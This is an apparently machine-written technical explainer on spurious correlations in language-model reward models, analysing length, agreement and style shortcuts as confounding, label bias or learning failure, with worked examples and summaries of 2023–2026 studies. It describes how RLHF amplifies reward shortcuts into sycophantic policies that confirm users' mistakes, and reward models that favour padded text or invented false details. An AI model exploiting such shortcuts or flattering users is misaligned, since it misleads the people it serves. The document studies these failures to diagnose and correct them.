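# Spurious Correlations in Reward Models Analysed as Causal Confounding

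## Reward models, their shortcuts and the causal terms needed to analyse them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to track how good people would find the response. Developers use these scores to train a language model further, or to pick the best of several outputs from it; researchers call this language model the policy. Most reward models learn from human or AI judgements about which of two responses is better, and many learn to give extra credit for length, agreement with the user or polished formatting. A shortcut is an attribute that a reward model rewards more than its contribution to quality justifies.

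Researchers usually describe shortcuts as spurious correlations, and several recent papers also call them confounding. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from associations, confounding means that two things correlate because a third causes both. Whether a shortcut fits this definition matters because a remedy designed for confounding can have no effect, or do harm, when something else produced the correlation.

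### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt $x$, two responses, and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

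Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

Training often starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. As Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the procedure, developers replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the labels, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one:

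$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Training on a pair raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, in proportion to the probability that the current model gives to the wrong outcome. A pair whose winner the model gave a 10% chance therefore changes the model much more than one whose winner it gave a 95% chance. The loss depends only on which response won, not on its quality or the annotators' reasons for choosing it. If the longer response won in 60% of the pairs, the model can lower its loss by adding a little to the score for length, unless other features it has learned already account for those wins.

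The loss also does not determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding any quantity $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt shifts both scores in a pair equally, so their difference and the likelihood stay the same, however large the dataset. The difference itself can be estimated from the data, since, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, it equals $\sigma^{-1}$ of the preference probability.

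*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later training stages of a language model, compares three public preference datasets scored by one reward model. Preferred responses scored 17.06 on average in Arena Human Preference and −4.23 in HH-RLHF. The Arena responses are also far longer, so a plot of score against length across the two datasets would show a steep line, but part or all of the slope could come from the arbitrary $b(x)$. The paper warns that scores should be read only within a dataset, where preferred responses lead rejected ones by 4.98 and 4.18 points respectively. Strictly, scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt.

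### How the score steers a policy

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-$N$ selection. The policy produces $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change. A larger $N$ selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

The other use is reinforcement learning, and when the reward comes from people's preferences the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Training changes the policy $\pi$ so as to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

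$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

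So the optimised policy is the old one with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point advantage multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. A prompt-only shift $b(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. However, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies.

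A small shortcut in the score can become a large one in the policy. Suppose that the reference policy endorses a user's mistaken claim 30% of the time, that endorsement is worth one extra point, and that the responses are otherwise equal. With $\beta = 0.5$ the optimised policy endorses the claim 76% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. For any attribute $g$ of a response,

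$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

at each prompt. The attribute becomes more common exactly when, among the reference policy's own responses, it goes together with the exponential weight. Best-of-$N$ obeys a parallel rule in which the weight depends on a response's rank among the reference policy's outputs. Two details of the result are easy to miss. A reference policy that practically never endorses the false claim leaves almost nothing to amplify. And because the weight is exponential, a few rare responses with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change as the pressure grows, even where the average scores point the other way.

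### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

For tasks with checkable answers, developers often don't use a reward model. Instead, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning used only rewards from such checks. Every training prompt had an unambiguous check, and the developers wanted to avoid a learned reward whose noise might dominate training.

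Essays, advice and conversation have no such check. One option is a rubric, a list of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for judging a response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as $\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. A language model often does the scoring, so the reward is only as good as that judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional scalar reward models entirely with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response before grading it. There, the policy itself does the grading.

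Other developers still use the older type of reward model. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, learned reward models and generative ones. It reports that the learned models offer efficient training and a steady signal but are more open to exploitation through superficial patterns. *Rufus-Air* orders its training stages by how exposed each reward is to such exploitation, so the stage with a Bradley–Terry reward model comes last. That stage raised the trained model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.56% to 52.97%, and it also needed a penalty on over-length responses.

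Rubrics do not remove the problem either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a rubric-based reward model fitted to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed when guided by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. A reward estimated from preferences can reflect unintended influences on those preferences, whether or not its criteria are named.

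### Length, agreement and style

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the primary-school arithmetic question "How many rolls do four boxes of twelve hold?" One response reads "4 × 12 = 48 rolls." The other restates the question, explains multiplication, checks the result by repeated addition and also arrives at 48. If the model scores the second response higher only because it is longer, it has a length shortcut. Such a shortcut is hard to identify partly because the explanation could make the second response better for a pupil who needed it.

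In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that length strongly influenced the results of RLHF and often overshadowed everything else in the reward, according to Wang, Zhao and colleagues. The length shortcut can now favour either long or short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. They took correct answers averaging 171 words, had a language model stretch them to 477, and recorded how often each reward model placed the correct answer above an incorrect one of ordinary length. Stretching should not have affected the results, but it had a significant effect for all five models. An older model, built on the DeBERTa language model, favoured the stretched answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, tended to place short wrong answers above long right ones.

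As an example of agreement, a user asks for the capital of Australia and says they think it is Canberra but are not sure. One response says that the capital is Canberra, and another says the same but opens with "Yes, you are right." The two are equally accurate, so if the reward model scores the second much higher, it is rewarding agreement. This does harm when a user suggests Sydney, because the same bonus then favours confirming a wrong answer.

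Sharma and colleagues provided early evidence, also in 2023. They separated agreement with a user's stated view from truthfulness and studied how the incentives in preference models can favour agreement, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). In a strict version of the test, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The five models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but one of the newer models reached 58%. Each model had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion, so an inability to identify it does not explain the result.

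Style includes attributes as trivial as the spacing between words. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, then the top-ranked reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They compared two responses to a question about whether a military takeover after an election can ever stabilise a country. The responses had identical wording, but the second had three spaces between words instead of one. The reward model scored the triple-spaced version higher, while a separate language model acting as judge preferred the original.

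More ordinary formatting also affected the score, but the effect depended on the prompt. Over a broad mixture of prompts, bold text raised the score by 0.39 points on average and lists had no measurable effect. On requests for how-to guides, lists raised it by 2.30 points. Some of that increase may be justified because lists suit instructions, so a higher score alone does not establish a shortcut. A subtler feature of style is resemblance to a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues found that this resemblance correlated with reward in all five of their reward models. The correlation was weak on average (about 0.1), but its absolute value was 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

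### The causal vocabulary

Skywork-V2-8B illustrates why correlations alone are a poor guide to how a reward model treats length. Fein and colleagues measured a positive correlation of 0.267 between response length and the model's score across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, yet they class the same model among those that penalise added length on school mathematics. The difference in prompts may explain some of the discrepancy. But the correlation also comes from responses whose lengths already differed, while the mathematics test measures how the score changes when someone makes an answer longer.

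As a simpler example of the distinction, suppose that a school wants to know whether private tutoring improves exam marks. It has records for 200 pupils, half of them from richer families, which hire tutors more often. In this invented data, tutoring adds exactly five points to every pupil's mark.

| | Tutored | Not tutored |
|---|---|---|
| Richer families | 80 pupils, average 75 | 20 pupils, average 70 |
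| Poorer families | 20 pupils, average 55 | 80 pupils, average 50 |
| All pupils | average 71 | average 54 |

The 17-point lead of the tutored pupils is a correct observation. Assigning tutors by lottery would be an intervention, and the expected gap in marks would then be five points. Statisticians write the observed average as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=1]$ and the average under intervention as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=1)]$, where $T$ stands for tutoring and $Y$ for the mark.

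Each pupil has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, the mark they would get with a tutor, and $Y(0)$, the mark they would get without one. The school sees only one of these for each pupil. The treatment effect is the average of $Y(1) - Y(0)$, the change in the mark when tutoring changes and everything else stays fixed.

The other twelve points come from family income, which leads to more tutoring and also raises marks in other ways, such as by paying for books and a quiet room. Income is a confounder, a common cause of tutoring and marks, and would make them correlate even if tutoring did nothing. A causal graph represents such assumptions as arrows from causes to effects, here tutoring → mark, income → tutoring and income → mark. The route tutoring ← income → mark is called a backdoor path because it connects tutoring to the mark but starts with an arrow pointing into tutoring. If the data include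 the confounder, a formula called backdoor adjustment can remove the association this path creates.

Tutoring may raise marks by making pupils practise more. Practice is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect (tutoring → practice → mark). Mediators and confounders both correlate with tutoring and with marks, but tutoring affects a mediator, whereas a confounder affects tutoring. Comparing pupils of equal family income therefore helps to isolate the effect of tutoring, while comparing pupils who practised equally removes part of that effect. "Everything else stays fixed" needs qualifying, because the total effect of tutoring includes the extra practice it causes and a direct effect excludes it.

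A selection effect can create a correlation between two variables that have no common cause. For example, a summer school might admit any pupil who either had a tutor or scored above 70. Every untutored pupil there scored above 70, while some tutored pupils scored lower, so the admission rule makes tutoring look harmful among the school's pupils. Preference datasets can be selected in a similar way, for instance when only users who choose to vote provide labels.

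In reward modelling, the treatment is an attribute of the response, such as its length, and two outcomes are worth studying. One is the reward model's score. For this outcome, anyone with access to the model can obtain the missing potential outcome by editing a response and scoring it again. The edit is the difficult part, because changing one attribute of a text tends to change others. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy therefore used three language models from different companies to rewrite the responses in their final tests.

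The other outcome is the annotator's label, which raises the same problem as the school example. An annotator saw one pair of responses, and nobody knows what they would have chosen had the responses been different. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example of confounding in which medical experts ask about niche topics, which draw answers full of jargon, and are also more inclined to like such answers. Expertise therefore influences both the text and the label. Length, agreement and style may or may not be linked to the label by a common cause of this kind, since several different causal graphs could produce the same correlations.

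Estimating a causal effect from data requires overlap, also called positivity, whatever the causal graph. This means that every relevant combination of values must occur in the data. If every richer pupil had a tutor and no poorer pupil did, a school could not tell the effect of tutoring from that of money. Overlap is hard to achieve with text because almost no exact response appears twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require it only for the underlying features that determine the reward, but even this weaker condition can fail. If questions about work always get formal answers, for example, we cannot learn from the data whether annotators would have liked an informal one, however many labels they supply.

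## Deciding whether a shortcut is confounding

If longer responses won 60% of the comparisons in a dataset, at least five causal structures could explain the pattern, and they call for different fixes. Some of them produce correlations that are not spurious in the strict sense. According to *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), the causal literature calls a correlation spurious when it arises without a direct causal explanation, which excludes a correlation that exists because annotators like long answers.

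### Five sources of the same correlation

The model that generated the responses is a common cause of length and approval if stronger models write answers that are both longer and better. Annotators then approve of long answers more often because those answers tend to be better, and the correlation would exist even if no annotator noticed length. The developer can correct for this by comparing long and short answers from the same generator. Drawing both responses in each pair from one generator is better still, because a difference between generators then cannot explain why the longer response won.

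The prompt and the user's aims can also be common causes, but they work less directly, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If an easy prompt raises approval of both responses equally, it doesn't affect which one wins. A user's aims cause problems by determining whose taste the data reflect. In the earlier medical experts example, most of the comparisons involving jargon would come from people who like it, and the reward model would apply their taste to lay readers too. Adjusting for the user's aims or assigning prompts to annotators at random fixes this.

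Label bias has a simpler structure (length → label). The annotator likes long answers, or skims them and takes length as a sign of effort. Comparing responses from the same generator does not help, because the annotator's preference for length affects those comparisons too. The developer has to change the labels, with different annotators or clearer instructions, or else prevent the reward model from using the attribute. Either way, someone must decide that the preference is unwanted, and preference data cannot settle that. Preferences also differ between datasets. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis by Findeis and colleagues of a single rule, preferring neutrality over information. On the relevant parts of two public datasets, the rule reproduced 58.0% of the human labels in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena.

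Length can also be a mediator between detail and real quality (detail → length → quality → label). A fuller explanation needs more words, and readers may rightly prefer it. A developer who subtracts length's entire contribution to the score also subtracts part of the value of the detail. The right correction in this case keeps this path and removes only the reward for words that add nothing.

Selecting which pairs to keep can create a correlation after the annotators have finished. Suppose the annotators don't care about length, so the longer response wins half the time. An older reward model picks the longer response in 70% of pairs, whichever one the annotator prefers. To reduce noise, a team keeps only the pairs on which the annotator and the older model agree. The longer response now wins 70% of the remaining pairs. Adjusting for the generator would not reveal the problem. The team has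 to restore the discarded pairs, or record enough about them to reweight the ones it kept.

The last possibility is a learning failure, in which the data would separate two attributes but the trained model does not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this with a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They trained ordinary Bradley–Terry models on datasets in which these two attributes were correlated to different degrees. When the test pairs had the same correlation as the training pairs, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at a correlation of zero to 67.6% at 0.9. On test pairs with a negative correlation, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8% over the same range of training correlations.

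The correlation was never perfect, so unlimited data would have been enough to identify the correct weights. The labels came from a formula, so they contained no unwanted preferences. The models had too few examples in which the two attributes diverged, and collecting or constructing more would fix the problem.

### A worked example with two generators

Suppose a strong and a weak generator each supply 500 answers. Of the strong generator's answers, 80% are long and 70% are good. Of the weak one's, 20% are long and 30% are good. Length and quality are independent within each generator. Annotators approve 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, regardless of length. They therefore approve 72% of the strong generator's answers (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30) and 48% of the weak one's.

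| | Long answers | Short answers | Gap in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong generator | 400 answers, 72% approved | 100 answers, 72% approved | 0 points |
| Weak generator | 100 answers, 48% approved | 400 answers, 48% approved | 0 points |
| Both together | 67.2% approved | 52.8% approved | 14.4 points |

The 14.4-point gap exists because 80% of the long answers come from the strong generator and 80% of the short ones from the weak generator. Backdoor adjustment measures the gap within each generator and averages the two, weighted by each generator's share of the data. This gives zero, which is the true effect of length. The confounding would be severe in a dataset that always paired an answer from the strong generator with one from the weak generator, because the longer answer would come from the strong generator in 94% of the pairs whose answers differed in length.

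If the annotators also prefer length, and approve any long answer 10 percentage points more often than a short one of equal quality, approval of long answers rises to 82% for the strong generator and 58% for the weak one, while approval of short answers is unchanged. The raw gap becomes 77.2 − 52.8 = 24.4 points, and the adjusted gap is 10. Adjustment removes the confounding but none of the label bias. The developer could not tell from these figures whether the remaining 10 points reflect an unwanted preference for length or a real benefit of longer answers.

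In this example, confounding can affect a reward model even though it reads the whole answer, because it may classify quality imperfectly. In the version where annotators have no taste for length, they approve 90% of good answers whether long or short, so a model that identified good answers perfectly would gain nothing from counting words. But suppose the model classifies quality correctly only 80% of the time. Among answers it classifies as good, 87% of the long ones and 71% of the short ones really are good, so the best available prediction of approval is about 9 points higher for a long answer. If the model is correct 95% of the time, the difference shrinks to about 3 points.

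*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case. Human preference depended only on content, but the reward model had a noisy measure of content and an exact measure of length. The fitted reward gave weight to length, so padding an answer raised its score. Confounding thus creates the correlation between length and preference, and length helps predict preference because the model measures quality imperfectly. A developer can adjust for the generator to address the confounding, or build a reward model that recognises quality better.

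### What the published graphs call a confounder

In the example, the generator is the confounder, and length is the treatment whose effect the developer wants to know. Several papers on reward models instead call length itself the confounder.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the length shortcut, draws a graph in which length influences the reward separately from the prompt and response, and calls length a confounding factor. It suggests that length and content may be correlated because they share a causal parent, or because annotators prefer longer text. If they share a parent, the confounder would be that parent rather than length. The annotators' preference is label bias. The graph uses one symbol for both cases, although they need different fixes.

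*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. Its graph has the textbook shape $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, where $X$ is the reasoning text, $Y$ its correctness score and $Z$ a set of features unrelated to correctness, such as style, step length and stock phrases. But these features are all part of the text, so fixing the text fixes them too. Backdoor adjustment requires the expected score of the same text at a different value of $Z$. No such text exists, so overlap, as discussed in the previous section, fails completely.

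Annotators see only the text, so a writer's habits can affect their label only through what is on the page. Reading $Z$ as those habits would therefore place it before the text, as the graph requires, but would remove the separate arrow from $Z$ to $Y$. Song and colleagues themselves explain that arrow as a tendency to give higher scores to steps containing certain patterns, whatever their logic, which is label bias.

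In Wang and colleagues' graph, the spurious factor influences part of the prompt-response pair, and a direct arrow from the factor to the label represents bias in human judgement. Their test data for sycophancy have a different structure. Each prompt contains a question and the user's tentative, correct answer. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response with 80% probability, and otherwise in front of the rejected one. No annotator reacted to the phrase. Correctness decided which response was chosen and, most of the time, which one carried the phrase, so it was a common cause of both. The experiment therefore tests a correlation produced by confounding rather than by the label bias shown in the graph.

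The causal graph in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible influences on the label $C$ into a contextual signal $S$, which depends on the prompt and both responses, and a context-free artifact $A$, which depends only on the responses. The open question is whether the graph should have an arrow from $A$ to $C$. If it should, the labels are biased, but $A$ and $C$ can be correlated even without that arrow, because the same two responses affect both $A$ and $S$, and $S$ affects $C$.

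Liu and colleagues prove that preference data cannot always settle the question. They write the probability that the first response wins as

$$P(C=1) = \sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$$

In the linear model $\beta_s S + \beta_a A$ (leaving out a noise term), if $A$ is always a fixed multiple of $S$, say $A = kS$, the data determine only the sum $\beta_s + k\beta_a$, so we can't tell whether $\beta_a$ is zero. This is again a failure of overlap. Another weakness of the graph is that an attribute can be context-free without being an artifact. Correct grammar, for example, depends only on the response, and it makes almost any answer better. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that the method built on this graph, which borrows responses from other prompts, has a guarantee that holds only if the graph is right.

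A newer proposal, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), identifies neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks length, bold text and similar features. Its causal graph treats these neurons as mediators between the response and its score, and includes no confounders. For two responses $x_1$ and $x_2$, the method compares $r(x_1, m^*)$ with $r(x_2, m^*)$, where $m^*$ holds the chosen neurons at fixed values. The difference between these scores is a controlled direct effect. The graph is suitable for studying how style affects the score, since the reward model's only input is the text, but it doesn't explain how style came to be correlated with the labels.

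Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw the clearest distinction, writing that the assumption of unconfoundedness "is about who scores the texts and not their contents". In their graph, the treatment is the entire prompt and both responses, and a confounder must influence the treatment as well as the label. Length cannot be a confounder because it is part of the treatment, but an annotator's expertise or goals can be when the annotator also wrote the prompt.

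The choice of rater can greatly affect the scores. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses with a shared rubric. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement, and the researchers used interviews to trace the consistent differences between them to incompatible clinical frameworks. If psychiatrists from each framework also wrote their own prompts, the framework would confound the data.

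This is consistent with the two-generator example, where nothing about the annotators caused the 14.4-point gap, because the two analyses use different treatments. The generator is not a confounder when the treatment is the whole text, since it can affect the label only through the text, but it confounds the effect of length alone because it also affects quality, which affects the label. Length is not the confounder in either analysis. Identifying a confounder therefore requires naming the treatment first, then looking for a cause of that treatment that also affects the label by another route.

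In the whole-text analysis, if a developer assigns texts to annotators at random and the data have enough overlap, the observed preferences equal the causal effect of the texts on the annotators. That effect includes any preference they have for longer texts, so a dataset can be free of confounding and still produce a reward model that scores long answers too highly.

### When a good judge would use the attribute

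*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) examines a similar problem in older language tasks by comparing two features that models had learned to rely on too heavily. A film title such as "Titanic" may correlate with positive reviews because search engines return good reviews of famous films, but replacing the title doesn't change a review's sentiment. The word "not" may correlate with contradiction in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but that task can't be done while ignoring "not".

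They describe the difference with two probabilities. For a feature $F$ with the value $f$ and a label $Y$ with the value $y$, averaged over contexts,

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(F \neq f) \neq y \mid F = f,\, Y = y\big), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(F = f) = y \mid F \neq f,\, Y \neq y\big).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A film title scores low on both, so Joshi and colleagues call it irrelevant. The word "not" has high PN and low PS because the correct label depends on it but is not determined by it alone. A common cause can strengthen the correlation between "not" and the label too, because the people who wrote the examples often negated a sentence to create a contradiction.

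Their experiments suggest that irrelevant and necessary features need different treatment. They used double exclamation marks, added to some examples, as the irrelevant feature and the share of words that two sentences have in common as the necessary one. They balanced the labels, trained a model only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested it on the other group. Performance carried over to the other group for exclamation marks, but models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. Deleting the overlap information from the model's internal representation also caused a large drop in accuracy on the hardest cases, whereas deleting the punctuation information did little harm.

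At least on prompts that need detail, length affects a response's quality without determining it, so it is more like the word "not" in a film review than like the film's title. Cutting a complete proof to ten words would usually make it incomplete, but adding two hundred words to a wrong proof would not make it right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar model the reward for conciseness as a curve that peaks at different levels for summaries and creative writing. They also observe that complete answers are rarely succinct, so a dataset may hold few examples that let a model learn the value of completeness separately from that of succinctness.

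In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward model should treat length differently from prompt to prompt. Their intuition is that "Explain to me like I'm five" invites a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a direct one. They trained on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, and compared an ordinary reward model with two that suppress the influence of length for every prompt. One was trained on data balanced by length, and the other, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score.

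Both methods removed the correlation between reward and length, which fell from 0.51 to about −0.1. Both also made the reward model worse at predicting human choices, with accuracy falling from 62.2% to 59.1% for balancing and 57.9% for ODIN. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length score and multiplies it by a weight predicted from the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + w(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

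Its accuracy was 63.2%, with an overall correlation of −0.02 between reward and length.

Bu and colleagues also report error rates for two kinds of data, but these are weaker evidence than they look. ODIN raised the error rate from 19% to 45% on "length-sensitive" data and lowered it from 64% to 39% on "length-neutral" data. The labels define these groups, since a pair is length-sensitive if the longer response won and length-neutral if the shorter one did. A model that always chose the longer response would therefore get every length-sensitive pair right and every length-neutral pair wrong. Weakening any model's preference for length will tend to raise errors in the first group and lower them in the second, even if no prompt calls for a longer answer.

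Two other results are more informative. The correlation between human ratings and length differed across posts from four online forums (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice), and the prompt-dependent model matched these differences more closely than ODIN did. Bu and colleagues also trained policies against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their responses with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The policy trained with the prompt-dependent reward won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, although its responses were shorter on average. The policy from length-balanced data, whose responses were less than half as long as the ordinary policy's, won 25% and lost 45%. GPT-4o's judgments may be biased towards longer responses, which would put the shortest ones at a disadvantage.

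These results support a context-dependent reward for length, but they don't establish that all of that reward is legitimate. A method judged by how well it predicts labels scores better for reproducing any preference in them, including one that varies by topic. If annotators skim legal answers and are impressed by long ones, a prompt-dependent weight will learn that preference too. The case for treating length as partly a legitimate cause of quality rests on examples like the proof and on the loss of accuracy when a method suppresses length everywhere.

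### Verdicts on length, agreement and style

Two comparisons are especially useful for diagnosing a shortcut. The first is between approval rates for responses with and without the attribute, within each generator and type of prompt. If the gap disappears, a common cause was responsible. In the second, annotators choose between a response and an edited copy in which only the attribute has changed. A consistent preference shows that the attribute affects their choices directly, through their taste or through a real benefit. If annotators are indifferent to the edit but the reward model still prefers one version, label bias cannot explain the model's preference.

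Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made the second comparison for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model exaggerated one attribute at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute. Averaged over the attributes, having more of the attribute correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. On the whole, the reward models had not simply copied a direct human preference for these attributes, but the results varied widely between attributes.

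Length correlates with preference for several reasons. Generators differ in both the length and quality of their responses, some annotators favour long text, and detailed responses take more words. Lamparth and colleagues also give length a mixed role, with a direct contribution through comprehensiveness and further effects through hedging and sycophancy. They add that preference data alone cannot fully identify this causal structure.

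The edited pairs measure only part of the length shortcut. Models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests preferred the more verbose version 60.1% of the time, but the edits lengthened concise answers with redundant phrases, so the figure measures a preference for padding, not for useful detail. The shortcut can also change sign. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions in mathematics. A general preference for long text cannot explain this, but problem difficulty might, if harder problems lead to both longer solutions and lower scores. Confounding is therefore one part of the length shortcut. Adjusting for the generator and the prompt is worthwhile, as is removing the reward for padding, but making the score insensitive to length on every prompt would be a mistake.

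Agreement with the user comes closest to strict confounding when users vote on answers to their own questions. A user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may say so in the prompt and may also vote for the answer that confirms it. The belief then influences both the treatment and the label, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's graph. If someone else judges the pair, the user's belief no longer directly influences the label.

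Correctness would remain as a second common cause, because users are often right and a correct answer then agrees with them. A reward model that cannot check the facts can therefore improve its predictions by rewarding agreement, just as an imperfect judge of quality gained from counting words in the two-generator example. The remedy is to include enough prompts in which the user is wrong and the annotator knows it.

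How much label bias adds seems to depend on whether people or language models supply the labels. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, human annotators chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. Language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, so preference data they label could contain a strong bias that these human annotators did not have. However, the edits mostly added praise and enthusiasm, so the result is weaker evidence of how annotators judge a response that confidently confirms their own mistake.

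A preference for a style can have more than one explanation. In the data used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the edited pairs for this attribute. The preference for lists therefore reflects what people chose, and the developer has to decide whether lists helped the reader, which is a real benefit, or merely looked organised, which is label bias. Adjusting for the generator will not show which.

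The preference for jargon looks more like a learning failure. Responses containing jargon won only 54.4% of training comparisons against responses without it, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the edited pairs. A confounder such as expertise could have produced the slight preference in the training data, but the models' preference was much stronger. In the test by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, triple spacing raised Skywork-V2-8B's score. This is probably a learning failure too, since there would be few preference pairs differing only in spacing from which a model could learn that spacing should not matter.

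Among stylistic features, resemblance to a particular language model's writing is the most likely case of confounding. The model that wrote a response determines both its style and much of its quality, so annotators could favour the style without noticing. A developer can test this directly if the dataset records which model wrote each response.

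## Measuring how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute

To measure how large a shortcut is, an audit has to estimate how much adding an attribute changes the reward model's score and how much the same edit changes people's preference for the response. The reward model is wrong only to the extent that the first effect exceeds the second. For example, a higher score for a recipe with numbered steps is accurate if cooks prefer numbered steps to the same degree.

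### Two effects of one edit

Let $Y(1)$ be a response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ the same response without it. The effect on the score is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0))\big]$$

where $X$ is the prompt. The effect on people is the share $h$ of pairs in which they prefer $Y(1)$, and 50% means that the attribute makes no difference. The Bradley–Terry model puts the two on one scale, because a share $h$ corresponds to a score gap of $\ln\big(h/(1-h)\big)$.

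Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found a large difference between a reward model's preferences and a judge's. They had language models add specific false details to answers to questions about invented events. The details raised the score from Skywork-V2-8B by 2.52 points on average, a lead that should win 93% of comparisons. A separate language model acting as judge preferred the embellished version in only 15.6% of pairs, which corresponds to a gap of about −1.7 points. The reward model's gap therefore exceeds the judge's by roughly 4.2 points. This figure is approximate because converting an average is not the same as averaging the converted values.

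That study used a language model in place of people, which is cheap but risky. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, consider a developer whose only evidence comes from a judge model that favours long responses. The developer cannot work out how a change affects real users from the judge's scores, and collecting more scores only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three proprietary language models acting as judges disagreed most with human choices on length and vagueness. An audit that relies on such a judge will miss any bias that the judge and the reward model share.

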